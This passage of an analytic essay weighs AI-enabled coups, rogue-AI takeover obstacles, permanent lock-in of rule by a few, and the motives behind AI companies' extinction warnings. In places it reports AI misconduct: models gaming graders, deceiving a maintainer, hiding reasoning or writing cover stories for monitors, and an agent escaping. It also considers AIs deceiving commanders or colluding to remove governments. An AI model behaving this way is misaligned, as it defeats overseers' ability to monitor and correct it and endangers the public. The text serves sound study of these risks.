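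A head of government starts with a large advantage because the army already takes orders from that office. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's forum post *AI-enabled coups* (2025) suggests that even someone who wanted to rule the whole world might do best to begin with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in superhuman AI. Linch, commenting on Cotra's post, thought governments were much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies than to be overpowered by one. The executive branch would then control which models were released and what they were trained to value. Linch added that this would concentrate power in its own way.

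### From intelligence to physical force

A company that could not win over its government would have to defeat or neutralise the country's army. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) gives a more detailed version of Mueller's objection about physical power. It is about rogue AI, but most of the argument also applies to companies.

Steckler once commanded a military unit with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control over the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment is locked up, needs people to operate it and is not connected to the internet. Even the drones the military calls AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, and a person has to switch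 them on or load them onto a catapult.

He says AI might get round this by taking over weapons the military had already put under AI control, building its own, or getting commanders to stand down.

Steckler thinks the military is unlikely to hand over enough of its weapons. It would have to replace much of what it owns with technology that doesn't yet exist, and it is slow to replace anything. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The change would take a long time, and people would meanwhile be growing more alert to the dangers of AI.

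But dependence on AI may grow faster than this history suggests. Cotra expects every country's military to end up wholly dependent on AI, and the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would affect armies as well as companies. A general who required a human decision for every shot might lose to an enemy who no longer did.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers some support for both sides. Judges already described AI as vital to a military at war, and the Pentagon used Claude widely enough to allow six months for its removal, which shows considerable dependence on such a new technology. But this was dependence on software, and removing Claude would not have grounded any helicopters. A supplier in that position could mislead an army's planners long before it could command the army's weapons.

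Slow adoption also has a drawback, which Steckler's cavalry example illustrates. An army with few AI weapons is hard to take over from inside because there is little to take over, but it may also be easier to defeat from outside, just as tanks could defeat cavalry.

To overpower a state, a company or a rogue AI would have to build its own arsenal. Steckler imagines it making weapons in autonomous factories, seizing factories that other people had automated, or persuading people to do the work. Greater intelligence would speed up the design of weapons more than their building and testing. Suppose a new weapon takes five years, with four for design and analysis and one for building and testing (these figures are invented). If AI sped up only the design and analysis, thinking ten times as fast would cut the total to 1.4 years, and thinking ten thousand times as fast would cut it to about one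 year. Better designs and more robots might shorten the building and testing, but somebody would first have to make the robots, and a large armaments factory is hard to hide from satellites and tax inspectors.

Getting an army to stand down requires much less hardware than defeating it. An AI might threaten, bribe or deceive the people who give the orders, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as nuclear weapons, that nobody dared to resist. Steckler's inventory is less reassuring here, because working helicopters would stay on the ground. Clive did not have to defeat all of Bengal's army at Plassey, because Mir Jafar had agreed not to fight. A deception would have to last, though, since soldiers who stood down because of a forged order might change their minds when they learned of the forgery.

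Steckler accepts that none of the obstacles is insurmountable by itself, but argues that so many would have to be overcome together that a takeover is improbable. How improbable depends on whether the obstacles are independent. If four independent steps each had a 50 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. But an AI clever enough to manage one step would probably be good at the others. If success at the first step raised the chance of each remaining step to 80 per cent, all four would succeed about 26 per cent of the time. Steckler has shown that a takeover would be hard for anything like today's agents and probably slow for much better ones, but not that the combined probability is tiny.

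He also thinks dramatic scenarios could backfire, because policymakers and security professionals are likely to dismiss them. He would rather campaigners focus on poorly controlled AI in military settings today, since many of the remedies would also help against a takeover.

### Which obstacles apply to both

A chief executive and a rogue AI attempting a takeover would face nearly the same physical obstacles, such as crews, locked hangars and construction times, but their other problems would differ.

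| Obstacle | A company's leaders | A rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons are offline and need human crews | Applies | Applies equally |
| Factories and weapons take time to build | Applies | Applies equally |
| Computing needs chips, electricity and repairs | Applies | Applies equally |
| Buying land, hiring staff and signing contracts | They can do this openly | It must work through people or conceal what it is |
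| Police can arrest whoever is responsible | Applies | It has nobody to arrest, but people can shut down the machines they find |
| The AI doing the work must follow the plotters' orders | Applies | It needs no human orders, though it may need help from other AI systems |

A company's greatest advantage is that it looks legitimate. It can build a robot factory, sell drones to the army and employ retired generals without anyone suspecting a coup. A rogue AI could have the same advantage if it controlled a company from within while the staff believed they were still in charge.

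A rogue AI might find allies that no chief executive could. Cotra suggests that if the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments, even if they had different goals. An American company that seized Washington would still have to face the Chinese army, and it could not expect China's AI to help it.

Because a company and a rogue AI face the same physical obstacles, some defences would hinder both, such as rules that keep weapons off the internet and require human crews to arm and launch them. These rules would do much less to hinder a president whose orders the crews already obey.

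## Whether control by a few would be permanent

If a company's leaders took over a state, how long they could hold it would determine whether the result was an existential catastrophe or a terrible period from which people eventually recovered. Twentieth-century history is mildly encouraging. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Soviet Union broke up after about seven decades. But those regimes depended on human soldiers, officials and heirs, whom AI might make unnecessary.

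### Why past dictatorships ended

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan concluded that totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer with better luck. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Only military defeat removed Hitler, who in Caplan's view faced no serious opposition at home. That view is a little too strong, since German officers nearly killed Hitler with a bomb in July 1944.

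After Stalin and Mao died, Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping began to move China towards a market economy. Caplan thinks the regimes softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because economic failure forced them to change. He points out that Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and that reform began when conditions were better. He thinks the Soviet Union might not have collapsed if the Politburo had considered only hardliners in 1985, instead of choosing Mikhail Gorbachev.

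These leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that other countries were richer and freer. A regime can cut its officials off from the outside world, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become weak enough for them to overthrow. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better country to compare it with and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated.

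Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5 per cent would imply about a 20 per cent chance of ending up with a single country. He admits that this is guesswork from very few cases, and his estimates are for rule lasting at least a thousand years, not for permanent rule. The gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent shows how much he expects a tyranny's survival to depend on having no outside rivals.

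It also makes him wary of some remedies. In a post on Econlib (2008), he warned that turning to world government to handle global risks could lead to a greater risk. The same worry applies to proposals for a single international authority over advanced AI. Such an authority might stop a company from taking power, but nobody outside it would be strong enough to check it.

### How AI could help a regime last

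Caplan did not expect better surveillance to prolong dictatorships much, because after Stalin the Soviet Union kept people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the main threat to a regime came from secret doubters inside the party, who might one day lead it. He imagined that a future regime might use brain scans to find them, or avoid succession by keeping its leader alive indefinitely. AI could achieve much the same result with less exotic technology, either by searching everything an official wrote over 30 years for signs of doubt or by replacing the official.

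| What has ended or softened past regimes | How AI could weaken it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | AI systems could go on following the dead ruler's wishes | Someone has to decide what those wishes mean in new situations |
| Fights over the succession | AI systems could enforce the ruler's choice of heir | Rivals might control different AI systems |
| Revolt | Machines could do the work and the policing, so strikes and crowds would achieve little | Sabotage, for as long as machines need human maintenance |
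| Soldiers or officials changing sides, as in Portugal in 1974 | AI could replace them | A single flaw or hack could turn all the replacements at once |
| Foreign enemies, as in Germany in 1945 | A large lead in AI could let one country subdue the others | Rivals with similar AI or nuclear weapons |
| Economic failure | AI could supply the rulers even if the public was poor | Shortages of chips or energy, and breakdowns nobody can repair |

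In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that control by a few could be permanent. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the founders' aims a little differently. An institution run by AI could keep a very detailed record of those aims, and perhaps a digital copy of a founder's mind to consult on hard cases. AI systems could check one another's decisions against the record and use earlier copies to restore any system that had drifted.

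A regime that keeps several copies of the record is very unlikely to lose it. Suppose it stores nine copies in different places, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in any year, and every year it corrects any copy that differs from the majority. The record would be at risk only if at least five copies were damaged in the same year, which would happen about once in 80 million years.

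Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it was strong enough to defeat every outside threat. They argue that this is possible, not that it is likely, and they assume that AI systems would faithfully pursue the aims people gave them.

Removing most of the old dangers to a dictatorship would not make it permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average. If AI removed nine tenths of that danger, the average would rise to 500 years. That would be appalling for the 20 generations who lived through it, but to last a million years on average, the regime would need a yearly chance of falling of only one in a million. How long it survived would therefore depend mostly on whichever danger AI handled worst.

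### What could still bring it down

Foreign rivals are the most obvious candidate for ending control by a few. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in a technology such as AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan objected that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do this. The leading AI developers have since stayed within months of one another, which supports his objection, although an intelligence explosion could make a lead of a few months long enough.

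Rival states might not help end a dictatorship if they were dictatorships too. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three totalitarian states divide the world. Caplan thinks this arrangement could be fairly stable, because officials who looked abroad would see the same misery as at home. The danger to such regimes would be states breaking away, since each new country might liberalise and make the others look bad.

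A rich regime might have less to fear from citizens comparing their lives with those of people abroad. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which control less of people's lives than totalitarian ones, have been quite durable. Many keep their citizens reasonably prosperous, so they can let them see the outside world. A company that ruled a comfortable population would resemble these governments more than Stalin's.

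The rulers might also turn on one another. Members of a small council would each have AI capable of plotting against the others. They could agree on terms and have AI systems enforce them, but they would then have to decide whether the systems' instructions can be changed. If the rulers can change the instructions, a reformer may eventually do so, as Gorbachev changed the Soviet Union's rules. If nobody can, the founders have to get them right the first time, for circumstances they cannot foresee. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) opens with Edmund Burke's remark that a state "without the means of some change" has no means of preserving itself.

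Backup copies of an AI system do not protect against a flaw in the original, because every copy contains it. Systems that share a flaw may all fail at the same time. Such a failure could free the public from control by a few, but it could also leave the AI systems in charge.

Finally, nobody has a good record of forecasting politics even a century ahead. Even Cold Takes, which had argued that AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years, concedes this kind of difficulty. *Weak point in "most important century"* calls this idea one of the weakest points in a longer case for the importance of this century, and describes the main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

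We know too little about the distant future to be confident either that a regime would last a million years or that something would end it. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition, a takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody could be certain that it was permanent.

### Permanent loss without a takeover

People could also lose their future without anyone seizing power. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. In her main scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, convincing fakes have made it hard to trust anything, and hackers can get in through people's mirrors and refrigerators. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across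 three continents. Markets crash, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments struggle with crises at home.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will do much more damage together than separately, and the total will be enough for a catastrophe. He assumes that no company or country comes to dominate the world, so this danger would exist even if the company-control argument failed. He considers such a catastrophe plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail, but doesn't claim that it is inevitable or even the most likely outcome.

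Harms can interact by making one another harder to repair. Engineers need to phone one another and buy parts to restore electricity, banks need electricity to restore payments, and a government can ration food only if people believe what it tells them. Suppose electricity, payments and public trust would each have a 99 per cent chance of recovering if it failed alone. If the three recoveries were independent, all of them would succeed 97 per cent of the time. If each chance dropped to 80 per cent because the other two had failed as well, all three would succeed only 51 per cent of the time, so assessing each harm separately would miss most of the danger.

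However, failing to recover in this example might only mean a very bad decade, and an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can reach the whole world quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that such a crisis would be irreversible.

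Something would also have to stop the survivors from rebuilding. A dictatorship that took power in the chaos could do that. Caplan thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever large movements believe that only great sacrifices can save the world from some danger, so a series of disasters could give a would-be ruler an opportunity.

People might also have lost the skills they needed. Carvalho explores this as part of an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy. In this scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they give AI companies their own, looser rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, until a few giants in the United States and China own much of the world economy in partnership with the security services. These giants could punish a country by cutting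 off software it can't do without, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

The owners in this scenario no longer need workers, so they have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. People who cannot compete with AI put less effort into learning difficult skills, and the next generation has fewer successful people to learn from. If this continued long enough, the public might be unable to run the economy even if they regained control of it.

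Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical remedy, along with changes to political institutions. Blocking the takeovers that would create these giants, for example, would make it harder for any one of them to coerce a country. But Carvalho acknowledges that, of the three dangers, only the concentration of the economy depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competitors. Elites could stop needing the public, and people could lose their skills, even if those companies faced strong competition. Ten competing companies could replace workers just as thoroughly as one, and perhaps faster. Competition policy is a good defence against rule by a single company, provided governments use it before they depend on that company for their revenue, but it would do little for people whose work is no longer needed.

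### Whether kind rulers would make it acceptable

Hadshar argues in a profile for 80,000 Hours that much would be lost even if the few people who gained permanent control turned out to be kind and competent. On some philosophical views, having a say in how one is governed matters in itself, so people who permanently lose it without their consent lose something important, however well they live. Someone who cares only about welfare will probably not find this convincing.

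That person should also worry about losing any way to correct mistakes. In 1850 many well-meaning people in Britain were proud that Parliament had abolished slavery in most of the empire and saw nothing wrong with denying women the vote. If they had held power permanently, no campaign could have changed the law. Hadshar asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Victorians or the Romans as permanent policy. Today's rulers presumably have blind spots too, and would be less likely to discover them if everyone around them, human or machine, depended on their favour.

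A small group also has a narrower range of values than humanity does. Even if it generously funded everything it considered worthwhile, it might never think to support a way of life that none of its members understood.

Hadshar also gives reasons why such a future might go well, although she doesn't find them particularly compelling. AI could make most people better off than the very richest are today. Rulers who were certain of keeping power would have no practical reason to censor or torture anyone. They might have taken power reluctantly, to end a race to build unsafe AI. With only one power left, they would have nobody to race against or fight, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons.

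Most of these benefits would last only as long as the rulers chose to provide them, and the public could do nothing if they stopped. The point about repression applies only once the rulers are completely secure, and they might do terrible things to become secure. A ruler could try to guard against all this by promising free elections in 20 years and arranging for control of the AI to pass to the winner, but that would no longer be permanent rule. Anyone who refused such an arrangement would have to be confident of never making a serious mistake, and that confidence is a reason to doubt their judgement.

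Whether permanent rule by kind rulers would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. One person might think it would achieve 90 per cent of what a free future could, while another might think it would achieve only 10 per cent and so call the loss drastic. It is easier to argue against such rule on the ground that the rulers might not stay kind.

### Whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse

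In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse than an AI one. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. A human who seized power would probably also be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which an AI seems less likely to be.

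However, an AI that seized power would not be a typical AI either, since its training would have failed in at least one important way. Davidson recognizes that this could reverse the comparison, because people know much less about what AI systems will value than about what humans value. Suppose, for illustration, that we could score values on a scale where higher is better. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and any human or AI that scores below 30 seizes power if it can. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the AI systems that seized power would average about 14 and the humans who did so about 26, even though AI systems have better values on average.

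Davidson thinks this overstates the problem, because whether an AI seizes power depends more on its respect for rules and other people's authority than on how good its goals are. Training might fail to teach an AI restraint but still teach it to care about roughly the right things. But he concedes that future systems will probably get much more of their training from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness.

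That concession has become more important since January 2025, when he wrote the note and described current models as "really nice and ethical". Reinforcement learning made later versions of OpenAI's o3 side more with their grader, and Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a real software maintainer. Both results weaken the assumption that developers will manage to reward only good behaviour, though neither shows what an AI would do with absolute power.

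In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one critic argued that an AI takeover was much more likely than a human takeover to end in extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead. An opponent answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. The opponent said that even Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace anyone with a machine they liked better. The critic thought most rulers would still want living people around, including tyrants who want others to cower before them.

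The critic also pointed out that people who survive under a dictator may one day get a better government, while extinction removes that chance. This is probably the best reason to prefer a human takeover, but it is much weaker if AI can make a dictatorship permanent.

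## Whether extinction warnings serve the companies that give them

Many people who fear company power distrust extinction warnings because AI companies are among those giving them. In May 2023 the heads of the leading developers joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk urged the industry to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain.

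### How a warning could pay

A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that this makes flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages people to adopt them and strengthens the companies. It also thinks these warnings encourage an arms race, because Americans who believe AI is that dangerous will want to keep it from China.

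Warnings could also help justify rules that hurt smaller competitors. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, an article for Byline Times, accuses AI companies of doing this with "unproven extinction warnings". Suppose a law required every developer to pay for a $20 million safety audit (an invented figure). The audit would cost a company with sales of $20 billion 0.1 per cent of its sales, but a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The large company might welcome the law even though it also had to pay.

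Ahmed adds that the companies want more influence over regulation. Politicians are likely to consult whoever seems to understand a new danger best, often the people building the technology. The AI Now Institute complains that technical experts already count as authorities on subjects they know little about, while nurses have to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) is more concerned with what the warnings keep out of the news. She notes that they came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She doesn't claim to know whether the executives are sincere, but argues that either way, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. Mueller has a similar complaint about the effect of AGI talk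 on policy.

Lennard also mentions that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings. This counts against the advertising theory, because the shares would probably have risen if investors had heard the warnings as an advertisement. But many things move share prices, so a few days of falls are weak evidence.

### The Distraction Argument

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Swoboda and colleagues turned this and similar articles into what they call the Distraction Argument:

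1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues challenge the premises. For each of the four effects, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

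Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about extinction, and some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms.

AI executives are also prominent in policy debates, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that these executives' lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms. But tobacco and energy executives also had great influence, and they usually played dangers down. AI executives therefore probably owe their influence more to money and position than to frightening predictions. Talk of extinction also gives governments a stronger reason to regulate.

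Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steered discussion towards future risks. In 2024, for example, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which a company trying to publicise those risks would be unlikely to do. This argument is much weaker now, because by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were regularly asking the public to think about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues also argued that frightening people is a risky strategy for a company because it invites regulation, and that point still holds.

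California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

The vetoed bill also complicates the charge about smaller rivals, because it concentrated on the largest models. Newsom complained that it overlooked smaller ones. OpenAI opposed the bill, which suggests a different kind of self-interest, with companies more willing to discuss extinction than to accept a binding law about it.

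Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention to one risk doesn't always reduce attention to another, and may even increase it. They concede some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent extinction. They are not entirely disinterested either, as one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

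They are right that the argument goes further than the evidence its supporters have given. But the laws they list do not disprove it, because nobody knows whether politicians would have passed more laws on present harms if they had heard less about extinction.

### Whether extinction stories reduce other worries

The warnings' effect on the public is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

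The researchers randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

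In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | P-value adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
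| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only result in the table that looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. That experiment's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 points, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Its participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

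This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening stories make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about legislation, because a person can rate every risk highly but a legislature has limited time for hearings and debate. A survey experiment cannot show which bills lawmakers would have passed, or whom they would have consulted, if the executives had talked about something else. It also cannot show the effects of years of such coverage.

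Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaign organisations, argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure. They draw partly on tests of campaign messages, and say that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talking about extinction is a poor way to distract the public, but it might suit a company that wanted to look responsible without provoking a campaign against it.

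### What the companies did in late 2026

On 24 November, Madison Mills reported for Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring it.

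Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Six days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give their wish for people to stay in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company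 would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Like the White House commitment, the proposal lacks detail. It does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published the company's scores. He admitted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

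Anthropic responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss reflects only the first stage of training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

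Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models. A limit on the first stage of training would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Ivanov roughly estimates how much the first problem matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with downloadable weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall. If that also held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had a reason to work around the limit.

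Most of this conduct has both a self-interested and a sincere explanation:

| What happened | Self-interested explanation | Sincere explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped | To avoid legal and political trouble | To fix the fault before it did serious harm |
| Employees told Axios that their companies' models were unsafe | Stories about very powerful secret models may impress investors | They were frightened and did not trust their executives |
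| OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures | To influence which yardstick the industry adopts | To make shared limits possible |
| OpenAI asked for limits on every company | To stop competitors from overtaking it | To be able to slow down without losing to less careful companies |
| OpenAI named no first limit, checker or penalty | To look responsible at no cost and head off stricter laws | To agree on principles before details |

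The pause and the employees' complaints suggest sincere alarm more than self-interest. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost", and a marketing campaign would not normally include staff accusing their bosses of caring too little about safety. The lack of compliance checks and penalties is better explained by self-interest, since a company that feared its competitors' recklessness should care a great deal about enforcement. Publishing the figures and asking for common limits are consistent with either explanation.

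Limits shared by competitors are especially hard to interpret because a safety agreement can look like a cartel. Companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, whatever their reasons. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill from July that would give AI companies a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. An agreement to slow down would go much further. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, so many of the leading companies seem to want some such agreement.

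### Whether the motive matters

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers every version of the charge clearly false. One of his reasons is that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had those companies. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

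Alexander also points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which is unlikely to help the companies building it.

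This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the warnings to sell their products. It doesn't refute Lennard's argument that the warnings are convenient whether or not anyone believes them, because an executive can sincerely fear AI and also notice that the fear is useful.

The executives' sincerity and self-interest don't determine whether they are right. A company that sells burglar alarms has a reason to warn people about burglary, but its customers can check the crime figures. Likewise, AISI's tests and the intrusions that Transluce discovered are evidence about AI whatever OpenAI hopes to gain. Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim, so the employees' account of unreleased models deserves more caution until independent researchers can test those models.

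People who fear company power also weaken their own case if they reject the warnings as hype. The strong form of the company-control argument assumes that AI will be able to replace soldiers and officials. If AI never becomes that capable, companies may still do a great deal of harm, but they are very unlikely to rule the world permanently.

A more consistent position is to take the danger seriously and keep the companies from writing the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises President Trump for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, similarly argues for ensuring that the companies' decisions serve the public interest.

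### Restricting access and spreading it

Even well-meant safety rules could concentrate power. Madison Mills reports that some people want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, with everyone else using products built on them. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models, but it would also give the companies the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a risk factor for a coup. Anthropic itself objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a model OpenAI had never meant to release.

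The opposite remedy is to give powerful AI to as many people as possible. OpenAI's *Our principles* promises this, warning that a handful of companies could otherwise control superintelligence. But wide access makes misuse easier. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who used a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Someone would still have to make the chemicals, which is much harder than designing them.

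Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of misusing it or losing it to thieves. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 3 per cent with three such organisations and about 63 per cent with 100. This doesn't prove that three is safer, because more organisations with strong AI would also mean more defenders, and a single failure among three might leave one of them in control of everyone else. If that control were permanent, humanity could not recover from it, as it usually can from a terrorist attack.

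Rules can resolve part of the conflict by distinguishing between using a model, inspecting it and owning a copy. A company can let the public use a model through a service that blocks dangerous requests, and let independent auditors examine it for hidden loyalties, without giving anyone the weights.

It also matters whether a rule limits which models companies may release or how capable those models may become. If companies may not release their strongest models but can keep improving them, the gap between what they have and what everyone else has will grow. If they must all stop at the same level of capability, the leader has to wait and the others can catch up. OpenAI's proposal would limit capability, so it could reduce both the danger of losing control of AI and the danger of one company pulling far ahead, but only if someone checks that every company obeys. Otherwise a company could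 secretly go past the limit and pull ahead while its competitors kept to the agreement.
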